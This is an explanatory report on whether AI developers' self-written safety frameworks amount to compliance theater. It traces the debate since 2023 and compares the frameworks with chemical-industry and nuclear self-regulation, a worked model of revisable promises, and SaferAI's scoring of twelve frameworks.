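# The charge that AI developers' self-written safety frameworks are compliance theater

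## What the frameworks promise and what the critics allege

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They cover a few dangers, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research. The companies write these documents themselves, and until recently no law required them to.

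Critics say that the frameworks calm the public and lawmakers while the companies keep doing what they would have done anyway. Defenders answer that the frameworks are an early attempt to manage risks that nobody yet knows how to measure, and that a voluntary rule is better than none. The critics do not all allege the same thing, so whether they are right depends a good deal on the specific allegation.

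### One commitment, from test to release

The core of most frameworks is the if-then commitment, a developer's promise to have certain protections (safeguards) in place if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability (the capability threshold). OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, includes such a commitment on biological and chemical weapons.

OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI system to do severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it gives meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to a novice with basic relevant training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or when,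 with laboratory equipment attached, it can produce a biological threat with no human involved. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reprints these thresholds beside those of other developers.

OpenAI's staff then test the model. Developers may compare a model's answers to long questions about weapons work with those of experts, or run uplift trials, which measure how much a novice gains from having the model. If the results put the model at High, OpenAI undertakes in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy it until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the model then gets security controls against theft and, for a public release, safeguards against misuse.

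Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, went through the framework clause by clause to see who decides that the risks are small enough and what each person involved may do. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members and chair and provides the resources for the work. The same person approves or rejects the group's recommendations and can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's wording has no ability to "filibuster". A committee of OpenAI's own board oversees these decisions. Outside experts inform the work, but under these clauses none of them can stop a release. OpenAI itself sets the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results, chooses the safeguards and judges whether they are good enough.

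Other developers use different names for much the same system. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic has long used AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of safeguards that it matches to levels of model capability. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Critics care most about pause commitments, which are promises to stop when the safeguards are not ready, because stopping would cost a company real money. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's first policy made a firm commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, after METR's comparison.

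### From a proposal to twelve policies

In 2023 ARC Evals, now known as METR, urged developers to publish "responsible scaling policies". ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices* defined such a policy as one that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue until the protections improve. Anthropic published the first on September 19, 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI followed in December with a "beta" of its Preparedness Framework.

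In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and to set out thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Both the commitments and the frameworks were voluntary, though the commitments did specify what the frameworks should contain.

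METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025: the three already named and those from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. More than half of the frameworks dated from 2025, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. An older edition of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Minimax among the signatories without a framework, and all three were still missing from the December count. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, describes the frameworks as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union, so whether they constrain anyone now matters for those laws too.

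### The dispute of 2023

The charge is almost as old as the frameworks. Five weeks after Anthropic published its first policy, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023) compared ARC Evals' proposal with ISO 31000, the general international standard for managing risk. Siméon Campos worked on AI standards for European and international bodies and had been studying nuclear safety.

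Campos complained mainly that the thresholds came without probabilities. Anthropic had written that a model at one of its levels was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world on its own. Campos replied that it makes a huge difference whether "unlikely" means one in ten or one in a thousand, and that nobody could hold a company to such a word after an accident. He noted that the American nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per year. He also criticized the lack of a systematic procedure for finding risks that the company had not thought of.

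Campos also criticized what he named the "white knight clause", an early form of what this report calls a competitor clause. It lets a company that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals go ahead with a dangerous system on the ground that the rivals would otherwise get there first. Campos argued that every company thinks this of itself, so the clause was "effectively killing commitments". He granted that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version. He concluded that the whole approach allowed "overselling while underdelivering", and proposed the plainer name "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

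Evan Hubinger made the opposing case in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. Many people at the time were calling for a pause in AI development. Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and that a responsible scaling policy is the place to write that condition down. He reasoned that companies give up future profits more readily than present ones, so the promise is easier to get while dangerous models are still some way off. Once most companies have made it, he argued, governments can easily impose it on the rest. In a comment on Campos's post, Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient. He thought the real disagreement was whether adopting them would make stricter regulation easier or harder to get.

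In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that if everyone had shared his views, there would have been a global pause backed by regulation. Since they did not, he supported responsible scaling policies as a compromise that people with very different estimates of the danger could accept. He saw a risk that governments would treat the policies as sufficient, and he stated outright that they were not. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, another early defence, also denied that the policies could replace regulation, but credited even Anthropic's preliminary text with creating urgency around protective measures.

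The two camps were closer than their tone suggests. Both thought the first policies were inadequate, and both wanted legislation. They disagreed about whether weak voluntary promises would lead to firmer commitments or take their place. One reader of Hubinger's post gave a reason for pessimism that still seems sound. A company that pauses "until" it believes things are safe, the reader wrote, feels the same competitive pressure when deciding whether to resume as it felt when deciding whether to stop. Later events partly supported both camps. Legislators did build on the frameworks, as Hubinger hoped, but the company with the firmest pause commitment gave it up.

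### What critics say now, and in what words

Much of the later criticism is mild, and a good part of it comes from people who want the frameworks to succeed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* judged Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents net-positive but underspecified and not conservative enough. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objected that Anthropic gave no rigorous justification for its quantitative thresholds and that no one would be held accountable if the company wrongly classed a dangerous model as safe. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but also, as Fortune (2025) reported, that he was glad overall to see the update.

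The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI threatens human survival, goes further than Kasirzadeh and accuses the companies of misleading people. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, it says they communicate "in ways that hide the hard problems". Brittney Gallagher makes the fullest current version of the critics' case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written in 2026 for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to the companies' policies and breaches of them. She sorts the failures into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

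Critics used sharper language after Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) includes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted credit for having called the policy "empty". A reader willing to give him the credit asked where he had said so beforehand. By the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined the argument. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) recounts an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin cited the lost pause commitment and a weaker document that Anthropic had written for legal compliance. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying a model and filtering its systems aggressively for biological risks. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were substantial. But they answer doubts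 about Anthropic's character better than doubts about its framework, since a company can show restraint for reasons unrelated to its published policy.

Neither Campos nor Gallagher uses the word "theater". "Safety-washing", modeled on "greenwashing", has been more common in online discussion, where some opponents of responsible scaling policies applied it to them. It means marketing oneself as safe because that is cheaper than being safe. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* explained that the accusation is hard to prove because nobody has established the correct approach to AI safety, whereas outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions. "Theater" appears in a minor blog, Prepare for AI, whose author defines "transparency theater" as making claims that no evidence could prove false. Such claims are a useful warning sign, but the definition is inadequate because a company can also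 make a testable promise to do something it had already planned.

### What would make it theater

Compliance theater is rule-following that reassures an audience but does not change what the organisation would have done anyway. The term does not cover a rule that neither reassures anyone nor changes conduct, which is merely idle, or a rule that does both, which works even if people somewhat overrate it.

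The definition does not require bad faith, so sincere people can produce compliance theater. Gallagher blames an arrangement in which companies write the rules and then judge their own performance, and she expressly does not blame negligent staff. The definition also applies more easily to single commitments than to whole documents, since the same framework may contain one rule that delays a release and another that describes what the company already does every week.

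The "would have done anyway" part is hard to test because nobody can observe what a company would have done without its framework. The evidence has to be indirect, such as a delayed release, money spent on security before it was needed, or a decision against the company's commercial interest that it can show it made because of the framework.

A framework can look like theater from outside when it is only weak or unfinished. A weak framework requires little, but those requirements may be real, and a developer that is open about the weakness has fooled nobody. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared the early commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a company releases to learn what is wrong with it. He suggested judging companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually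 resolve the open questions. A year earlier, Campos had responded to a version of this defence by asking for an example, from any industry, of such standards rising within five years. His request is fair, and it exposes a gap in Karnofsky's test, because frequent revision is a good sign only if the revisions improve the framework.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and recommends that outsiders check. The lack of an outside check is a serious fault, but it doesn't show whether a company kept its word.

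No model has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, it had recently described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats, which is roughly the High level. Critical was well beyond that, and OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to it. A rule about an unreached threshold cannot have stopped a release, but that alone doesn't make it theater, because the rule may lead a company to build safeguards early or hire people to run the tests. The rule has already made a difference if OpenAI did such things because of it, but the charge of theater starts to apply if OpenAI did nothing while pointing to the threshold as a protection. The developer itself also reports whether a model has reached the threshold, so an unreached threshold is weak evidence of anything until someone else has checked the measurement.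 Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's policy, has said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

The other hard case is a rule that takes little or no effort to follow, which does not by itself make the rule theater. Anthropic's first policy included a promise to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, which is easy for a company of its size. But an officer with access to the test results might change a major decision, and the post might not exist without the policy. By contrast, a promise to run tests that the engineers would have run anyway changes nothing today, although it could begin to matter if they are later in a hurry. It becomes theater if the developer presents it as a sign of restraint and people accept it as one.

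### Four claims and the evidence for them

The charge of theater comes apart into four claims, and a critic may be right about some of them and wrong about others.

One claim is that a framework's wording leaves the developer free to release what it likes. Support for this would include clauses that let management overrule its own advisers, thresholds too vague for anyone to tell whether a model has crossed them, and exceptions like Campos's white knight clause. The claim would be weaker if a reader could describe in advance a release that the text forbids, and if someone other than the person who wants the release had the power to prevent it. Coggins and colleagues remark that OpenAI's framework is materially "nothing more than a PDF file". This goes too far, since a contract is also just a document, and what matters for either is whether anybody can invoke it.

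Critics also claim that developers change their frameworks when the rules would constrain them. The best evidence for this is timing, as when a company loosens a rule days before releasing a model that would have broken it. The evidence is stronger if the company leaves the change out of its list of revisions. Mowshowitz disliked Anthropic's 2026 revision but still thought that officially breaking a commitment showed more integrity than silently breaking it later. Loosening a rule proves less by itself, because a developer that discovers it drew a threshold badly should redraw it. Tighter rules in later versions would be evidence against the critics' claim, and a developer keeping a rule that went against its interests would be stronger evidence.

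A third claim is that developers violate their frameworks without consequence. A company cannot violate a text that permits everything, so a critic who also makes the claim about wording must apply the two claims to different clauses. Establishing the third claim requires a rule clear enough to break, a documented departure from it, and no subsequent correction, delay or penalty. Gallagher alleges departures at OpenAI and xAI; both companies maintained that the rule in question did not apply. The claim would be weaker if developers turned out to have kept burdensome promises, or if someone caught a breach and the company faced some consequence.

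The remaining claim is that outsiders are more reassured than the facts warrant. The charge of theater depends on this claim, because an empty document that nobody believes is not theater. Supporting it requires evidence of what people thought, and some of that evidence comes from the frameworks' defenders. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always flagged that it might, but admits that it had "been easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post wrote that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had told him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. After the Seoul summit, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* complained that people noted which companies had such documents but gave almost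 no attention to their contents or to whether the companies followed them.

On the other side, Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a "voluntary framework" in the first sentence of its announcement, and Yudkowsky says he never had the faintest credence in it. But all these people follow the industry closely. Finding out what legislators, customers and the general public took the frameworks to mean would take surveys or the record of legislative debates.

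## What theory and other industries say about self-written rules

Companies, schools and hospitals often adopt rules that have little effect on their daily work, and sociologists can explain this without assuming that anyone is lying. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt the rules their society regards as proper, whether or not those rules help with the work. Doing so brings them legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival. Where the rules would get in the way, managers relax internal control and let the work carry on as before. Sociologists call the resulting gap between rules and practice decoupling.

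AI developers are good candidates for the behavior Meyer and Rowan describe. Lawmakers and customers cannot judge for themselves whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, but they can see whether its developer has published a framework with thresholds. Since the Seoul summit of 2024, a large developer without one has looked careless. On Meyer and Rowan's account, some developers would publish a framework mainly because serious developers have one, and it might barely affect their engineers' work.

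Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which forbade discrimination but were vague about what employers had to do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she described how employers set up equal-opportunity offices and written grievance procedures, which showed attention to the law whether or not hiring changed. She later argued that courts came to accept these structures as evidence of compliance, and that employers thereby helped define the law they were supposed to obey. Her argument bears on AI because several recent laws refer to frameworks that developers write themselves.

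Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of its work, and that their certificates give more reassurance than their inspections justify. An auditor of an AI developer could confirm that the safety committee met, kept minutes and signed the right forms without learning whether the company's tests can detect a dangerous model.

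### Two kinds of gap

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, thought the usual understanding of decoupling was too narrow. They drew attention to a gap between means and ends, where an organisation follows its policy exactly but the policy fails to achieve its purpose. Most researchers had looked for a gap between policy and practice, where an organisation doesn't do what it says.

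Both are easy to imagine at an AI company. There would be a gap between policy and practice if a framework promised a full set of weapons tests before every release, but a team two days from launch relied on results from an earlier version of the model. Alternatively, the team might run every test on time, but the tests might consist of written questions about virology when a novice's real obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill. The company would then have kept its promise, but nobody would know any more about whether the model is dangerous.

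A compliance review would catch the skipped tests but pass the useless ones. A critic who looks only for broken promises may therefore miss the worse problem, and a developer that proves it kept its promises has answered only part of the criticism. Kasirzadeh's complaint that Anthropic had not justified its thresholds is about whether the means serve the ends. But useless tests that a company would not otherwise have run are not compliance theater in the sense used here, because the framework did change what the company did, even though the change served no purpose.

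### What the right to revise does to a promise

Economists have a different worry, which applies even to a developer that makes its promise sincerely. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has promised to stop if a model reaches a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready, and this happens. Stopping would cost the developer 10, mostly in lost sales and ground lost to rivals. Releasing the model in open breach of the promise would cost 12, because customers, staff and officials would react badly. If the promise is fixed, these are the developer's only choices, so it stops.

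If the developer can rewrite the promise before the release, it does so and then releases the model. Critics complain and a few journalists notice, which lowers the developer's payoff by 4.

The written penalty is still 12, but nobody will ever incur it because the right to revise caps the penalty at 4. The promise therefore holds only when the loss from stopping is less than 4. It would still produce some short delays with small losses, and an observer who had seen a few of them could easily conclude that the promise was firm.

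A required notice period, if it is long enough, can make stopping the better choice for the developer. Suppose that the developer would lose 1 a month during a ten-month stop, or 10 in total. If it revises its promise instead, it loses 4, plus 1 for every month of notice, because the old promise stays in force until the notice runs out. With three months' notice it would lose 7 by revising, so it still revises. With nine months' notice it would lose 13, so it does better to stop. An outside auditor can have the same effect. Suppose that there is no notice period, but the auditor publishes an opinion on every revision, and the developer would lose a further 7 in trust if the opinion were damning. It would then lose 11 by revising, so it stops.

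| Arrangement (illustrative) | Stop | Break openly | Revise first | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed promise | 10 | 12 | not possible | stop |
| Promise revisable at will | 10 | 12 | 4 | revise |
| Revisable with three months' notice | 10 | 12 | 7 | revise |
| Revisable with nine months' notice | 10 | 12 | 13 | stop |
| Revisable, with a public audit opinion | 10 | 12 | 11 | stop |

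Both devices have weaknesses. A developer that expects to reach the threshold can give notice early and avoid most of the wait, although this tells everyone what it expects and gives them months to object. The auditor's opinion helps only if it matters to someone the developer cares about.

The table also leaves out the easiest way to avoid a promise, which is to decide that the model has not reached the threshold. If reading ambiguous test results generously lowers the developer's payoff by only 2, then even a fixed promise fails. Making a promise harder to revise may therefore push a company toward misjudging its own tests, which is close to the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Unlike a notice period, an auditor who can see the raw results helps with this problem.

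Allowing revisions also makes sense because some thresholds will turn out to be in the wrong place, and a developer that stops at one of those loses 10 without making anyone safer. A framework could address this by letting the developer tighten its rules immediately but loosen them only after giving notice.

How well the example fits a real company depends on how much the company would lose by stopping or by revising its framework. It loses more by stopping when rivals carry on, as Anthropic argued when it withdrew its pause commitment in 2026. It loses almost nothing by revising the framework if few people read it, but a good deal if many of its staff joined because of it.

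### The case for promising more than one does

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, the management scholars Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued that differences between what a company says and what it does are not necessarily bad and may stimulate improvement. They were writing about corporate social responsibility (CSR), the promises companies make about the environment, labour and so on. Their reasoning starts from the idea that talk is a kind of action. A company that announces an ambition gives its employees and critics something to hold it to.

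Lisa Koep interviewed corporate social responsibility professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States. According to a summary by her publisher, Emerald Publishing, she found that public statements prompted action inside companies and made them answerable to outsiders. One executive called such statements a "commitment device". These findings offer some support for self-written rules, but her interviewees make their living from this work, so one would expect them to think well of public statements.

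For AI developers, the argument would rest on staff, reputation and later law. Researchers who joined a company because of its framework may object, resign or talk to reporters when managers want to weaken it. A company that has advertised its caution has more to lose from a scandal. Legislators can also turn a published promise into a legal duty, as Hubinger hoped in 2023 that they would. In the example above, these pressures raise the cost of revising above 4.

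But a promise can also lower the pressure on a company, because officials and journalists may take it as proof that someone has dealt with the problem and stop looking. Theory alone can't show which effect is larger, but the American chemical industry offers an unusually good test.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent to 14 percent, and most people could not tell one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme named Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

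*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Its six codes set out more than 100 management practices, but none limited how much a company could pollute. Each company chose its own targets, and it could have met a requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Once a year the company graded its own progress and the chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to verify. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The industry association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

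Most of this also appears in AI safety frameworks. King and Lenox tested whether such an arrangement could work. Some scholars had predicted that it would, because executives would shame laggards in closed meetings, new values would spread through the companies, and members would learn better methods from each other. Others had predicted that companies with poor records would join to hide them and then make little effort.

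The test was possible because large American plants have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which between 130 and 160 were members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

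They found that companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, but found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. In the simpler version of their analysis, members improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between plants, and they advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm. Their models also explained only a small part of why some plants improved more than others.

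Over the same decade, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. A member company could therefore have truthfully said that its pollution had fallen sharply since it joined. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme contributed little to the decline. AI developers who cite better safeguards as proof that their frameworks work face the same problem, with a much smaller comparison group.

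The study is hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join. Perhaps the members were firms that found it unusually difficult to cut pollution, and would have done even worse without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* In an earlier draft, they give the example of Dow Chemical, which might join because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant would then become part of the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Such cases let researchers separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

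Their published study covers 3,278 plants of 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to statistically equivalent plants whose owners did not. For comparison, pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year. I would not rely on the exact figure, because the earlier draft, with a smaller sample, mostly found no effect on pollution per employee, and an increase of 7 to 9 percent only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the two studies nor the draft found the average reduction in pollution that the programme promised.

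The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that taking part cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3 percent, or about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants. A different statistical method also found a reduction, but of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

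One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. King and Lenox had noted that sharing good methods works best when the improvement also benefits the company. If the same holds for AI, developers would probably keep promises to protect model weights from theft more reliably than promises to limit what paying customers can do, because the weights are valuable property.

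On pollution, Responsible Care comes close to compliance theater, because it reassured influential people without measurably improving what members did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that policymakers had praised the programme as a model for other industries despite scarce evidence that it worked. They also cite a study by Michael Givel, who used the association's once confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The label does not fit the programme's record on accidents, although the companies, the association and the codes were the same.

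The industry later added outside checks to its programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to King and Lenox that the old codes had been replaced by a modernized management system and a mandatory security programme that outsiders would verify. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates the requirement that all participants get independent certification to 2005. The poor results on pollution therefore come from the version without outside checks, which is the version most like the early AI frameworks.

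### Who is watching

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when those that had committed to regulate themselves followed through by improving their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

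The finding about threats can be reconciled with King and Lenox's conclusion that self-regulation is hard to sustain without sanctions. A company that signs up under threat may only want the regulator to go away, whereas one that signs up freely may intend to comply, and inspections then help it do so when compliance becomes inconvenient. Ruvinsky's summary in *Virtue or Else* is that regulators' monitoring matters more than their threats, and she quotes Short's suggestion that activists can supply "another set of eyeballs". Short and Toffel insist that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

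*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a related study by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators responded by inspecting those facilities less. But the study found this improvement only at facilities with clean records. A regulator that cuts inspections whenever a company makes such a promise will therefore inspect some facilities less without evidence that they have improved.

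AI developers published their frameworks without an explicit legal threat, which is a good sign by Short and Toffel's findings, but they did not face the close surveillance that those findings also favor. For most of the period since 2023, no regulator was responsible for checking whether a developer followed its framework, and the Midas Project and similar groups could see only what the companies made public.

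### The nuclear operators

Defenders of self-regulation have a better example in the American nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over one hundred interviews, describes the institute as a surprising success. It says the industry's safety practices were appalling before the accident and that INPO did much to transform them.

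INPO had several things that Responsible Care lacked. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, emphasizes that its inspectors were experienced plant operators. He also points out that under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, the operators in effect insured one another, so each stood to pay for a disaster at someone else's plant. Membership was voluntary in theory, but a plant outside INPO would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance.

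INPO could also turn to a government regulator. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, report that it twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry was small, and government regulation had reduced competition among its members, so an operator could close a reactor for repairs without fear of losing customers to a rival.

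The evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed on pollution. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by a government watchdog group, accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of letting significant safety problems fester for years. If that is right, the threat of government enforcement behind INPO was often weak. Nearly every nuclear operator also joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as economists did in the chemical industry. They therefore can't separate INPO's effect as cleanly from the effects of new regulations, better equipment or the alarm that followed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

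### How far the comparison carries

King later named some features of effective programmes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for his own institution, the Tuck School of Business. They use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, have clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and have a forum for making new rules. *Policing pollution*, an early study of Responsible Care from the Australian Institute of Criminology, likewise suggested that voluntary compliance by most firms may depend on coercing the few that would otherwise free-ride.

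The AI industry looks closer in size to nuclear power than to chemicals. METR counted twelve frameworks, and a dozen companies can watch one another in a way that 1,500 cannot. They also share a reputation to some extent, since an accident at one would probably bring regulation on them all. But King and Lenox warned that a trade association that wants to protect its members' reputation can work on public perception and leave the underlying problem alone.

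Unlike the nuclear operators in INPO, AI developers compete fiercely, so a company that pauses may lose customers within weeks. The nuclear operators also had to pay for one another's disasters, and AI developers do not. Antitrust law, which King and Lenox cite as one reason the chemical association could not punish its members, also makes it risky for AI companies to agree on when to stop. Laws in California, New York and the European Union may now supply some of the missing outside pressure.

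Safety frameworks also differ from both programmes in who writes them. Responsible Care was one set of codes for the whole association, and no member could rewrite it alone, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its framework whenever its leadership agrees. This is the easy revision described in the worked example. But separate frameworks have the advantage that readers can compare them, for example by checking whether Anthropic's promises more than xAI's. King and Lenox worried that a common code would act as a smoke screen, making careless firms look like careful ones.

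The comparison is weakest on measurement. Chemical plants release pollution every day, and scientists know roughly how toxic each substance is. The frameworks deal with catastrophes that have not happened, so several years without one are little evidence of whether the safeguards work. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", and warned that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible because outsiders do not have the figures. They had ten years of emissions reports that federal law required from members and non-members alike. For AI developers, most of the comparable evidence is test results that the companies chose to publish.

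## What the wording of the frameworks commits developers to

Outsiders see only some of the developers' test results, but they can read the published frameworks in full. Several groups have read them to work out what each developer would have to do if it followed its own rules exactly. Their readings are the most direct evidence on whether the wording leaves developers free to release what they like.

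### Sixty-five criteria

The most detailed reading comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks). Siméon Campos, a co-author, complained in 2023 that Anthropic's thresholds came without probabilities, and the criteria now include this point.

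A framework could score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. It got 0 if the developer never mentioned the subject, 25 percent for a sparse treatment and 50 percent for a structured one with important gaps. A firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider". One criterion was how often the developer promised to test its models. Anthropic scored 100 percent because it fixed the interval both in months and in growth of computing power. Naver, a Korean internet company, got 90 percent for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve developers got 10 percent or less because they didn't commit to a regular schedule.

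Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. G42, an Emirati company, was third with 24, followed by Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18. The researchers calculated that a framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

These scores apply to the 2025 versions of the frameworks: OpenAI's from April, Anthropic's version 2.2 from May, xAI's from August and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 from September. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026.

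It is hard to say how bad a score of 34 percent is, because the researchers call their standard aspirational and did not try it on an airline or a nuclear operator. The scores are more useful for comparing developers with each other, though the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third.

The figure of 54 percent is more informative, because some company has already put each of those promises in writing. But the leading developers may not be able to make them all easily. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best promise came from a company outside the five that lead in AI capability. Such a company risks little by promising a lot if its models are nowhere near dangerous, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it may face less pressure to carry out what it writes.

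This kind of reading assesses only what developers write, and they may take precautions they never write down or fail to take ones they do. The researchers also gave credit for having a rule regardless of its quality, so a developer could score well for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold too high to matter. This helps explain why Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts safety research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

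### What the company must decide, and who checks

Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50 percent for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. They are much weaker on what that decision must be. Four frameworks scored 50 percent for promising to halt development when safeguards fall short, and none scored higher. xAI's was one of the four, though xAI wrote only that it "may" shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". That promise seems hard to break, because the wording also allows xAI to leave the system running.

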